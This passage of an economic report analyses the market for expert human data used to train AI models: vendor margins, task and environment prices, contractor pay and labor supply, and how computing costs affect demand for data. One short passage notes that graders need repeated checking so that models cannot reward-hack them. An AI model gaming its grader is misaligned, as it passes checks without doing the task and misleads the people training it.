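On these assumptions, the price of an hour of the same expert's time rose 9 percent between 2025 and mid-2026, while the expert's pay stayed the same. Reaching 56 percent would raise the price another 52 percent. If the labs refused to pay more than $134 an hour, the expert's rate would have to fall to $59 instead.

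Mercor can also raise its margin by selling products that require few new hours of work, such as software or a dataset that several customers buy, so neither outcome is the most likely one. The forecast may assume such sales. It is also meant for investors, and a startup raising money has a strong incentive to show them rising margins.

The vendor's $45 has to cover its costs, including inference (running AI models). Foody wrote in November 2026 that Mercor spends three times as much on inference as on its employees' salaries. The company made a profit of only $6 million in the first half of 2025, according to Sacra.

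Review adds to the price. With one hour of review for every three of writing, as in the house-sale example, each hour of writing costs the lab $180. A lab that hires accountants directly avoids the vendor's share, but it still has to pay reviewers and do its own recruiting.

### Prices per task and per environment

Labs often buy finished items instead of paying by the hour. The best public price data comes from 18 people at labs and startups whom Barber and Denain interviewed for their January 2026 article. Several said an RL task costs $200 to $2,000. One founder had heard of $20,000 for a task, but only rarely, and the interviewees linked that price to especially complex software engineering.

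At $135 an hour, $200 buys an hour and a half of an expert's time and $2,000 buys about 15 hours. That is a believable range for work that runs from writing one question with a checkable answer to preparing a folder of documents, a reference solution and a tested grader. At the same rate, a $20,000 task represents 148 hours, or nearly a month of full-time work. In practice some of the money goes to engineers and to test runs with models, so the experts' hours are fewer. (For comparison, the startup Mechanize estimates that a lab uses about $2,400 of computing per task in training.)

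Environments cost more, and the price depends on how closely they match the original. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the price of a simple copy of a website at about $20,000. One interviewee mentioned figures around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. The paper explains that startups have overseas developers rebuild sites such as DoorDash. Most of the $20,000 therefore pays for programming, so it is weak evidence of what specialists earn.

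One such environment can support hundreds of tasks. If each supports 200, the website copy adds $100 to the cost of each task and the Slack copy adds $1,500. The tasks are the main expense unless the environment is expensive, in which case the software can cost more. Coding environments, however, usually hold just one task each.

The lab can also reuse an environment for its next model. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. Three hundred of them would cost $6 million, which is under 1 percent of the $1 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on data in 2025. So simple website copies can't account for much of the labs' data budgets unless the labs keep needing new ones.

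Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. A researcher at a smaller lab told Barber and Denain about deals of $300,000 to $500,000. Such a deal buys 150 to 2,500 tasks, depending on the price per task.

Exclusivity may explain much of the spread in task prices, because buyers pay four to five times the ordinary price for exclusive use. A task that sells for $400 when competitors can also buy it would cost $1,600 to $2,000 as an exclusive. The interviewees' range of $200 to $2,000 doesn't separate the two kinds of sale, so quotes at opposite ends could be for nearly the same work.

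The size of the premium makes sense in a market where about five companies do most of the buying. A vendor that could sell to all five would need about five times the non-exclusive price to break even on an exclusive sale. Most startups can't reach that many customers. Kourabi and Patel found that almost all of them focus on one to three, and that most sell under exclusive contracts. A startup with two likely buyers would earn more from one exclusive sale at four times the non-exclusive price than from selling to both.

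Buyers are trying to bring these prices down. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, probably to make them compete and to make their products interchangeable. They add that investors attracted by a lively market can subsidize costs further. Today's prices may therefore be too low for some sellers to survive.

Mercor's May 2026 listing for lawyers is more recent than these quotes, but it shows only the lawyers' pay, which is $1,750 to $2,150 for a copied workspace. If Mercor keeps its usual third of the price, the lab pays about $2,600 to $3,200. That is more than the usual price of a task but far less than that of a website copy, which seems reasonable for a set of files that can support several tasks.

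### Why average pay can rise while every rate falls

Sources give very different figures for average pay. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for applicants, puts the US average for AI trainers at $31 an hour in early 2026. The median on AITraining.jobs is $50, and Mercor reports an average of $110 for its own workforce. All three may be accurate, because they cover different mixes of people. The guide includes basic labeling, for instance, while Mercor's workforce leans toward specialists.

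The same problem affects comparisons over time. Suppose a vendor employs generalists, who label and compare ordinary answers, and specialists such as lawyers and doctors. In the second year it cuts the generalists' rate by 20 percent and the specialists' rate by 10 percent, but buys many more specialist hours:

| | Year 1 rate | Year 1 hours | Year 2 rate | Year 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists | $20 | 80,000 | $16 | 60,000 |
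| Specialists | $100 | 20,000 | $90 | 90,000 |
| **Average or total** | **$36.00** | **100,000** | **$60.40** | **150,000** |

Average pay rises by 68 percent, even though specialists and other workers both earn less per hour, because the higher-paid specialists do three fifths of the work in the second year, up from one fifth in the first.

The remedy is to hold the mix of work constant, as statistical offices do when they measure consumer prices. If the first year's hours are used for both years, average pay falls 14 percent, to $30.80. If the second year's hours are used, it falls 11 percent, from $68.00 to $60.40. Either figure describes the change in pay much better than the 68 percent rise. No vendor publishes the hours and rates for each kind of work that these calculations require.

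Mercor's average rose from more than $85 an hour to $110, an increase of up to 29 percent, possibly because specialists did a larger share of the hours. If specialists earn $120 an hour and generalists $21, the average rises from $85 to $110 when generalists' share of the hours falls from 35 percent to 10 percent, even if nobody's pay changes. EconoTimes also doesn't explain whether the $110 is an average of paid hours or of listings, so the two figures may not be comparable.

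The industry seems to be shifting toward expert work. Experts now make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS. Breaking Even This Week reports that Scale closed its team of generalist contractors in Dallas in October 2025 to concentrate on technical and expert work.

A vendor's margin is also an average across its contracts, so it can rise without the vendor taking a larger cut of each one. Mercor's margin rose by six percentage points between 2025 and mid-2026, but the company may have just sold more of the work that was already most profitable.

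### What has happened to pay for the same work

The clearest evidence is that Mercor cut pay by 24 percent, from $21 to $16 an hour, for the people who tagged videos for Meta. *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage*, Wilkins's article based on reporting by Business Insider, dates the cut to November 2025, when a project called Nova replaced the original one, Musen.

In its offer email, Mercor justified the lower rate by citing steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. Someone who had worked 30 hours a week on Musen would need more than 39 on Nova to earn the same $630. Some Musen contractors had already seen their promised hours shrink, according to VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Mercor's head of communications called the workers' claims "inaccurate".

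It is unclear whether Meta's price fell as well. If contractors received 73 percent of revenue, the 2025 average, Meta paid $28.77 for each hour that earned a contractor $21. If Mercor kept charging that price after the pay cut, the contractors' share dropped to 56 percent. If Mercor kept the same share of revenue, Meta's price fell to $21.92. A pay cut is therefore not evidence that human data has become cheaper for the labs.

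Pay on Outlier fell further. *Breaking Even This Week* reports that effective rates dropped from about $50 to about $20 an hour. One project paid $0.99 for three minutes of work, the most it allowed every two days. That is $19.80 an hour, but only about $15 a month. Five current and former contractors interviewed for Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* also complained of lower pay and less work after Meta bought its stake in Scale. Because OpenAI and Google paused their work with Scale at the time, some of this decline reflects one company's loss of customers rather than a fall in the value of the work.

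Appen's contractors allege the steepest pay cuts, of up to 90 percent. A translator in North Africa told Capital Brief that their pay had fallen from $24 an hour to $3 (*'Slap in the face': Appen accused of slashing pay rates for contractors*). Appen has been shrinking for years, so its rates may have fallen faster than the market's.

All of these cuts affected generalists or language workers. There is no comparable record for doctors, lawyers or senior engineers, and the few hints available don't show a similar fall. For example, AfterQuery's coding advertisements from nine months ago offer $50 and $70 an hour, and those from the last three or four months offer $70 to $80. The jobs are different (the $50 role is for college-level software engineering), so this is very weak evidence that pay has risen. But if rates for programmers had fallen by a quarter, as they did for Meta's video taggers,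 the newer advertisements would probably offer less than the older ones.

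## Who supplies the expertise and on what terms

Mercor could cut its video taggers' pay by 24 percent because thousands of them accepted the new rate. A person's reservation wage, the lowest pay they will accept for a job, depends mostly on what else they could do with the time. A cardiologist who can earn $200 an hour covering a hospital shift has little reason to grade chatbot answers for $60. An illustrator Dzieza interviewed, who had lost 85 percent of her work within a year, tagged videos for $21. A vendor that needs 1,000 accountants has to offer enough to attract the thousandth most willing one, so pay depends on how many qualified people have poor alternatives.

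### The premium for irregular work

People who keep time free for a project often get paid for only part of it, so they need a higher rate than in a steady job. Let *v* be what a person could earn per hour in steady work, *s* the share of the reserved hours that the vendor pays for, and *u* the value to that person of an hour spent waiting. Then

reservation wage = (v − (1 − s) × u) ÷ s

The screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes a typical case in *I Work in Hollywood* (2026). Managers planned a project of 20 hours a week for two months, but she got 10 hours a week for two weeks before it ended without notice. In those two weeks, *s* was 0.5. Someone who could have earned $30 an hour elsewhere would need $60 an hour to break even, or $50 if the waiting time was worth $10 an hour. In an extract published by Longreads, Fowler says she was hired for and fired from seven projects in about three months.

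A doctor who logs on in the evening when she likes hardly needs a premium for irregular hours, because an hour without tasks is just free time. Irregular hours are hardest on people who depend on the work. But those people also tend to have the worst alternatives, and many accept the hours anyway.

The economists Mas and Pallais measured the premium in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (2017) by offering applicants for a US call center different combinations of pay and conditions. The average applicant would give up 20 percent of pay to avoid a schedule set by the employer at short notice, and 8 percent to work from home. At those rates, someone earning $80 in a job with a steady schedule would want $100 for the same job with an unpredictable one, or $92 if they could do it from home. Lawyers may value these conditions differently from call center applicants.

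### Five million registered, 30,000 at work

Foody wrote in November 2026 that Mercor has "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train models. Very few of them can be earning much, because if two thirds of Mercor's June billings went to contractors, they received $111 million, or an average of about $22 each.

The roughly 30,000 people who work in a given week are 0.6 percent of Mercor's network. The number who work at some point in a year is higher, because different people work in different weeks. But even if Mercor replaced its whole workforce every month, 360,000 people would work in a year, about 7 percent of the network.

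Most of the others have applied or signed up without getting work. According to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025 and had about 30,000 active contractors that October. The automated interview takes 20 minutes, and the result also counts for later projects. Each additional interview costs vendors almost nothing, so they have no reason to stop recruiting when they have enough people. The former content marketer in Dzieza's article applied for dozens of Mercor jobs and got three.

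Other vendors have large networks too. Contrary Research puts Surge AI's network at about one million annotators, Turing's at three million developers, and Handshake's at 18 million students and alumni. Many people sign up with several vendors, so adding these numbers would count some people more than once.

A big network also doesn't guarantee the right expert. Mercor has advertised for a physicist specializing in general relativity and a physician with experience of Rwandan primary care, according to Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026). Few people meet the second description, and a vendor needs one who is available when the work comes up.

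Supply is much less tight in broader professions. The same article reports that Mercor paid contractors more than $4 million a day in July 2026, enough for about 255,000 hours a week at its average rate of $110 an hour. The US has more than 800,000 employed lawyers. If 1 percent of them worked eight hours a week, they would supply 64,000 hours, a quarter of what Mercor buys from all professions.

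Mercor has also added hours quickly. In October 2025 it paid contractors $1.5 million a day at an average of $85 an hour, which is about 124,000 hours a week. The total doubled in nine months, while the reported number of contractors stayed at "more than 30,000". Either the typical contractor now works twice as many hours, or the head count is out of date.

### Pay compared with the regular job

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes median wages by occupation. An employee also gets benefits such as health insurance and paid leave, which make up about 30 percent of private employers' spending on compensation. A contractor without another job therefore needs to earn roughly an employee's wage divided by 0.7 to be equally well off.

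| Occupation | Official median hourly wage, May 2024 | Contract rate of equal value | Lowest and highest platform medians for the field, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | $39 | $56 | $18 to $180 |
| Registered nurses | $45 | $64 | $37 to $180 |
| Software developers | $64 | $91 | $30 to $110 |
| Lawyers | $73 | $104 | $20 to $141 |
| Physicians | Over $115 | Over $164 | $37 to $180 |

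The last column uses the AITraining.jobs figures, which combine medicine with nursing and include roles outside the US. The official wage figures are also two and a half years old. If wages have grown by 3.5 percent a year since then, they are now about 9 percent higher than those figures.

The $80 median for law, medicine and finance is about twice an accountant's regular wage, close to a lawyer's, and well below a physician's. The $60 median for coding is slightly less than a US developer earns. These medians cover several professions or countries, so an accountant can't count on finding work at $80.

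Whether $80 an hour is attractive depends partly on whether the person already has a job. A lawyer with a salaried job already has health insurance, so she may welcome a few extra hours at that rate. A lawyer who has lost her job would need $104 an hour to match her old pay and benefits, and more once she counts unpaid hours. She may still accept $80 if nobody offers her a similar job.

*The Doctors Training Large Models Can't Keep Going* (2026), a Chinese-language article based on interviews with three medical professionals who left such work, describes a similar pattern. One had earned about 5,000 yuan a month in community clinics and 13,000 grading a health chatbot, a job that required little clinical experience. A dermatologist with more than 20 years of experience tried similar work part-time and turned down further offers. According to Huxiu's summary of the article, she objected that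 the company wanted only diagnoses of common diseases, which made no use of her experience.

### Who does the work

Bianet describes four groups of workers: laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and other creative workers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who want extra income. Nobody has published reliable figures on the size of each group. Journalists' interviews probably overrepresent unhappy workers, and vendors' success stories satisfied ones.

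The people Dzieza interviewed mostly needed the money. A television writer lost a recurring job when the production company began drafting episodes with ChatGPT, and Mercor became his only source of income. A tutor had lost his job to a chatbot. Some did well, including a playwright who made $10,000 a month.

Specialists who have other jobs can leave this work more easily. Human Resources Director describes Amanda Brown, a biology professor in Texas who took projects from Mercor and Handshake because the pay looked good, but then found that the hours grew and the deadlines tightened. Moneywise's *'Workers are treated like cattle'* also describes doctors, lawyers and investment bankers who do this work on the side. Mercor recommends its expert jobs to PhD students and postdocs, who have advanced knowledge and low incomes and so are probably among the cheapest experts to hire.

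In the one survey that asked data workers about pay, the Communications Workers of America, a union, and the advocacy group TechEquity found median pay of $15 an hour among 160 US workers in 2025. The sample wasn't random, and many respondents did general rating work, so the result is weak evidence of what specialists such as oncologists earn.

### Does weak hiring enlarge the supply?

White-collar hiring in the US is weak. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to Axios. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes more from reduced hiring than from layoffs.

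If only 2 percent of the people who would have held those missing jobs train AI instead, that is 30,000 people, as many as work for Mercor in a week. The true share is unknown, and some of the people affected have found other careers. Still, expert feedback employs so few people compared with the white-collar labor market that even a mild hiring slump can supply a lot of workers. In August 2025, job postings on Handshake's site had fallen by more than 16 percent in a year and each received 26 percent more applications, while the company was recruiting job seekers to train AI.

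The evidence that AI caused the slump is mixed. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no clear fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

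The cause of the slump has little effect on pay today, because unemployed graduates will accept low pay either way, but it matters a great deal for the next ten years. If high interest rates or earlier overhiring caused the slump, a recovery would draw these people back into ordinary jobs and vendors would have to pay more. If AI caused it, the supply of people willing to do this work could keep growing. The Chinese dermatologist already has fewer alternatives, because AI health assistants now answer many of the questions that patients used to pay her to answer online.

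Either way, weak entry-level hiring mainly adds people with degrees and little experience. It doesn't produce many senior surgeons.

### What could make experts more expensive

Lawsuits are the most concrete risk to the vendors' costs. According to Dzieza, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor in six months by March 2026. They argue that Mercor controls them so closely that they are legally employees. For example, its monitoring software tracks working time to the second, and time it classifies as unproductive can be deducted from pay. Workers had previously brought similar suits against Surge AI and Scale AI, and Scale was settling.

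If a vendor had to treat its workers as employees, the added cost would depend on the worker. For a specialist who earns $90 an hour, and for whom the lab pays $135, the vendor would owe payroll taxes of 7.65 percent, or about $7 an hour. If it also had to pay for one previously unpaid hour of training or waiting for every ten paid hours, that would add another $10, including tax. Passing on the full $17 would raise the lab's price by 13 percent, to $152. Most of these specialists work too few hours to qualify for overtime or for the health insurance that large US employers must offer full-time staff.

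Generalists would gain proportionally more, since the law would guarantee them a minimum wage. Mercor's $16 rate was below the minimum in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that the company wouldn't actively hire in those states for the project, but that people already on it could continue. If the vendors lose in court, they could recruit elsewhere, so higher labor standards in one state may leave its residents with less work.

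Confidentiality and employment rules also limit who can supply expertise. Lawyers can't hand over clients' files, doctors can't freely share patient records, and many employers restrict outside work. *Human Resources Director* warns companies that their staff may be selling valuable knowledge. There are no public figures on how many experts these rules keep away, but the rules probably favor retired, self-employed and unemployed people over employees of large firms.

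Dzieza describes teams of professionals who invent a company and write a hundred or more emails, forecasts and meeting notes for it, sometimes over several 16-hour days. Much of that work would be unnecessary if a firm could sell its real files.

Some experts refuse to train a model that might replace them. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist, found that a model no longer needed her corrections after about a week. She concluded that she was making it "more of a monster" and moved to a sales job, according to Human Resources Director. But when a few people refuse, it has little effect on pay if others can do the same work. One graphic designer told Dzieza that she hated generative AI but signed up because she had to pay her rent.

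### What holds pay down

Mercor's contractors live in more than 45 countries, and India is the largest source, followed by the US. The company's first client paid $500 a week for a developer. Mercor kept about 30 percent, which left the developer about $8.75 an hour for a 40-hour week. The job was ordinary software work in 2023, but it shows how much less a skilled programmer can cost outside the US.

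Location still protects many experts from foreign competition. Only 18 percent of the roles on AITraining.jobs are open to applicants anywhere in the world. An Indian accountant can learn US tax law, but a lab that wants to know how an emergency room in Ohio works needs someone who has worked in one.

The small number of buyers also keeps pay low, because a vendor that loses one buyer may lose a large part of its business. When a lab changes its instructions and each task takes longer, the vendor's cost estimate becomes too low. According to Dzieza, vendors often respond by cutting pay or telling people to work faster. One retail expert's target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half.

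Economists have a simple formula for how far a powerful buyer can push pay below the value of the work:

pay = value of an extra hour to the buyer × e ÷ (1 + e)

Here *e* is the percentage by which the supply of hours falls if that buyer cuts pay by 1 percent. If *e* is 4, workers receive 80 percent of what their last hour is worth to the buyer. If it is 1, they receive half. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube et al., 2020) estimated *e* at about 0.1 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks. At that level, a buyer could pay as little as 9 percent of the work's value, though buyers don't necessarily do so.

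Experts with good jobs are much more likely to leave when pay falls, so *e* should be far higher for them. Workers can also move between vendors (AITraining.jobs tracks 89 platforms), but confidentiality agreements make this harder because people can't tell a new vendor exactly what they did for the last one. Matthew McMullen, an industry executive, told Dzieza that "this silence is like their pricing power". The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu thinks workers may need organizations like unions to stop companies from playing them off against each other.

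Vendors can push experts only so far before quality suffers. The retail expert whose target times kept shrinking eventually asked chatbots to help write her tasks, which vendors forbid because labs pay for human knowledge. A vendor that pushes its experts too hard may end up selling labs text they could have generated themselves.

### Where experts are scarce

Mercor tells applicants that expert evaluators are "hard to find and limited in supply", which is true in some fields but clearly false in others.

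The shortage is probably worst among senior physicians. Their regular work pays more than most of these projects, they have little spare time, and a hiring slump among graduates doesn't add to their number. Labs that want many more of their hours will have to pay more. The same goes for lawyers and scientists with narrow specialties, which would explain offers such as $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. These groups are small, though, so a single large order can create a shortage that disappears when the project ends.

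Accountants, general lawyers and nurses are easier to find because there are many of them, and a few hours a week from a small fraction would be enough. Accountants' pay in particular could fall. In the house-sale example, a cut from $80 to $60 would still leave it above the $56 that matches the typical accountant's wage and benefits. In software, junior programmers are plentiful worldwide, but senior engineers are harder to recruit because they have well-paid alternatives.

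Vendors have more writers, designers, journalists and recent graduates without a specialty than they need, and can fill projects with them even after cutting pay. A field can move into surplus quickly when models improve. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week, until the models became so good that he struggled to finish one. His project ended, and after five months without work he saw requests only for medical experts, human resources managers and teachers.

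## Why demand may grow with computing power

The biggest labs' computing budgets are growing three- or fourfold a year, and many people in the industry expect spending on data to grow too, because they think more of one makes the other more useful. A lab with ten times as many chips gains more from a good training task and wastes more computing on a bad one. But computing can also replace human work, because a lab with plenty of chips can have a model write tasks instead of paying people.

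### The cost of training on one task

The best-known calculation comes from Mechanize, a startup that sells RL tasks and so benefits if labs pay more for them. In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, added up what a lab spends on computing when it trains a model on a single task. The model makes 64 attempts, and each attempt produces 500,000 tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write. At the time, outside developers paid $15 per million tokens for the output of Grok 4, a leading model. One training run therefore costs

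500,000 × 64 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480 per task

and if the lab uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. Erdil and colleagues compare spending that much on a $100 task to putting cheap tires on a Ferrari. They predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

The 500,000 tokens were a forecast, based on Mechanize's experience that attempts at difficult tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens and on the fivefold annual growth Epoch AI had observed. The five runs are an assumption. At 100,000 tokens, they cost $480, which is why the essay called it inefficient to pay much less than $500 for a task in 2025. Erdil and colleagues give 64 attempts as the number used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, but DeepSeek's published paper reports 16.

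Changing one input at a time gives very different totals:

| Assumption | Computing per run | Computing over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's figures | $480 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt | $96 | $480 |
| 2.5 million tokens per attempt | $2,400 | $12,000 |
| 16 attempts | $120 | $600 |
| 1,000 attempts | $7,500 | $37,500 |
| $5 per million tokens | $160 | $800 |
| One run instead of five | $480 | $480 |
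| Ten runs instead of five | $480 | $4,800 |

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task.

The $15 is the weakest input because it is a selling price, which includes the seller's margin. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* uses leaked projections to put OpenAI's gross margin at 33 percent in 2025 and 52 to 67 percent in later years. If those margins applied to each token sold, the lab's cost would be about $1,600 in 2025 and $800 to $1,150 later, rather than Mechanize's $2,400. The margins cover OpenAI's whole business, so they are a rough guide. Epoch AI notes that the price of running a model of any given capability falls fast, although a lab usually trains its newest model, which costs more to run.

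Erdil and colleagues argue for using the selling price because a lab could have sold the same computing to customers. That is right when chips are scarce, as they were for OpenAI in 2025, when it had to buy expensive extra capacity at short notice. When chips would otherwise sit idle, the lab's own cost is the better measure. The calculation also leaves out some costs, such as updating the model after the attempts and running a second model to grade them.

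Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates a much lower cost. He assumes that each attempt costs $0.10 to $1, compared with Mechanize's $7.50, and that a task is attempted 100 to 1,000 times over its life, for a total of $10 to $1,000. At $5 per million tokens, his cost per attempt corresponds to 20,000 to 200,000 tokens. So apart from the markup, he and Mechanize disagree mostly about how long a typical attempt is. Greenblatt thinks labs also train on many small tasks, and he accepts that the gap narrows for the hardest software work. Outsiders know little about these runs, and a commenter on Redwood Research's blog thought his total was 10 to 100 times too low.

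### When a cheap task is a waste

Expensive computing makes a good task worth more only if the lab can't easily fix or discard the bad ones. Suppose a lab can buy simple tasks for $100, half of them with a faulty grader, or careful ones for $1,000, a tenth of them faulty. If training on each task costs $2,400, the cost per sound task is

simple: ($100 + $2,400) ÷ 0.5 = $5,000

careful: ($1,000 + $2,400) ÷ 0.9 = $3,778

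and the lab should buy the expensive ones. If training costs only $240 per task, the simple ones win, at $680 against $1,378. The two are equal when training costs $1,025.

Now suppose the lab can detect every faulty task before training for $50. It then wastes no training, and a sound simple task costs $2,700, compared with $3,567 for a careful one. Simple tasks are again less expensive, even though the price of computing hasn't changed.

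Real faults are harder to find than that. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes many rounds of checking to make a grader resist reward hacking. OpenAI found substantive problems in 59.4 percent of 138 tasks it checked in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, according to Huxiu's *AI Data Companies on the Rampage* (2026, in Chinese). People had already vetted the test once, though those 138 tasks may not be typical of it. Checking also can't increase how much a model learns from a simple task.

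Buyers seem to be getting stricter. Huxiu's *The Hidden World of Large-Model Data* (2026) reports that Chinese labs now train models with and without a supplier's data and drop suppliers whose data doesn't help, which supports the view that quality matters to labs. It also describes an order worth 5 million yuan that passed through so many subcontractors that the labelers received 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. They labeled the first 5 percent carefully and padded out the rest, which shows that a high price doesn't guarantee quality.

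Mechanize's prediction was too high for ordinary tasks. In January 2026, Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, a range with a geometric mean of about $630. Greenblatt was closer. He had expected the prediction to be at least ten times too high for the average environment, which would mean a few hundred dollars. Mercor's May listing for lawyers implied a price within Mechanize's range, but that price was for files that could support several tasks.

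Prices in China in November 2026 were lower still. Huxiu reports 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) for a record of how a real user worked, and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete workflow across several programs. Chinese labs have less computing power, so Mechanize's argument implies that prices there should be lower. There seem to be no comparable public quotes from American buyers since the August deadline.

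### What happens when computing gets cheaper

Economists measure how easily a buyer can replace one input with another by the elasticity of substitution, *s*. If *s* is 0, the lab needs data and computing in fixed proportions. The higher *s* is, the more easily computing can take the place of data. A standard formula for the amount of useful training *Y* that a lab gets from data *D* and computing *C* is

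Y = [a × D^((s−1)/s) + (1 − a) × C^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

where *a* is the weight of data. The lab gets the most for its money if the last dollar spent on data adds as much as the last dollar spent on computing. That condition gives

D ÷ C = k × (computing price ÷ data price)^s

where *k* is a constant that depends on *a* and *s*. Multiplying both sides by the data price and dividing by the computing price turns quantities into spending:

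data spending ÷ computing spending = k × (data price ÷ computing price)^(1−s)

If computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to data, the price ratio on the right rises tenfold. If *s* is 0.5, the spending ratio then rises by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

| *s* | Data used per unit of computing | Data spending per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | Falls to 32% | 3.2 times as much |
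| 1 | Falls to 10% | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Falls to 3% | Falls to 32% |
| 2 | Falls to 1% | Falls to 10% |

In the 0.5 row, the lab uses less data per unit of computing but spends a larger share of its budget on data, because computing has become so cheap that data accounts for most of the spending. For values above 1, the lab replaces data with computing so readily that data's share shrinks.

Computing could realistically become ten times cheaper relative to expert work within a few years. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculated for Epoch AI that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing did about 1.8 times as much work. If that yearly gain continues, and the prices of raw computing and expert work stay the same, the tenfold change would take about four years.

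There seems to be no published estimate of *s* for expert data. The nearest thing is a model of AI research that Greenblatt proposed and Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. The model makes progress proportional to research labor^0.55 × computing^0.45, a form in which *s* is 1. But the labor in it is done by researchers, or by AI doing research, so the model doesn't show how easily a lab can do without expert data such as an accountant's rubric.

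Mechanize's forecast also implies a value of *s* closer to 1 than its Ferrari comparison suggests. Erdil and colleagues expect spending on data and computing to rise in proportion to each other. If computing keeps getting cheaper relative to data, the formula gives that result only when *s* is 1.

### Computing budgets now

Anthropic's computing bill rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). It spent $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about $29 billion. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

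These totals include the computing that serves customers, so spending on research and training is a fairer comparison with spending on human data. Barber and Denain cite a projection of $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, about double the year before. The Decoder later gave figures for training of $32 billion in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027, and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030.

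| Computing | Human data | Data as a share of computing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research, 2025: about $9.5B | OpenAI, 2025: $1B reported | 11% |
| Anthropic, all uses, October 2025 to September 2026: about $21B | Anthropic, RL environments only: $1B discussed | 5% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, all uses, 2026: about $79B | All AI developers, 2026: about $8B | 10% |

The last percentage is too high for the whole industry because it leaves out computing by Google, Meta and every other developer. The first two rely on data budgets that neither company has confirmed. Wallstreetcn's *Is the Core of AI Competition Shifting* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's figures, puts Anthropic's total costs for 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion for computing. The remaining $2.9 billion is a loose upper limit on Anthropic's data spending that year, since it also had to cover salaries and everything else.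 Spending of $1 billion on human data would have been more than a third of it.

Data's share of spending probably fell between 2025 and 2026. Human data spending grew by about 60 to 100 percent on this report's estimates, while OpenAI's computing budget tripled and Anthropic's quadrupled. Measured against OpenAI's research computing alone, which was projected to double, data's share was at best stable. Computing was getting cheaper per unit of work, so the formula would put *s* at 1 or higher.

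But that is one year of rough data, and labs may have wanted to buy more than they could get. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only limit on the company's revenue was how fast it could make tasks of the required quality. If many sellers have this problem, labs spend less on data than they would like to, and the falling share is a poor guide to *s*.

### Does human data cost more than training?

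Zhu and Kang seem to contradict all of this in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They estimate that human data cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. To get this figure, they divided the revenue of data companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox by the cost of the final training runs of leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

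The revenue also includes whatever the vendors sold to car makers, government agencies and developers whose models aren't on the list, as well as data that the labs bought for experiments and never used in a released model. But it leaves out work by the labs' own staff.

The computing side omits far more, as Zhu and Kang state in their footnotes. It counts only final training runs, which produce the released models, and leaves out the many experiments and abandoned attempts that come before them. Epoch AI finds that final runs are a minority of research computing. If the vendors on the list took in about $2 billion in 2024, a ratio of 3.1 implies that all the final runs together cost about $650 million. In 2025, OpenAI's research computing alone cost about twice the $4.5 billion that five large vendors could have billed under generous assumptions.

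Final training runs are still cheap by this standard. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need 69 million hours to perform 10^26. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, much less than the $1 billion a year that a large lab reportedly spends on data. So Zhu and Kang's comparison may well still hold as they define it, but it can't show that data is the larger part of a lab's budget.

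Zhu and Kang's claim that data costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024 is wrong for the market as a whole. Scale AI alone had a run rate of $760 million in 2023, and 88 times that is $67 billion. They attribute the figure to Mercor's growth, so it may be an average of the companies' growth rates, which gives a tiny company that grows a hundredfold as much weight as a very large one.

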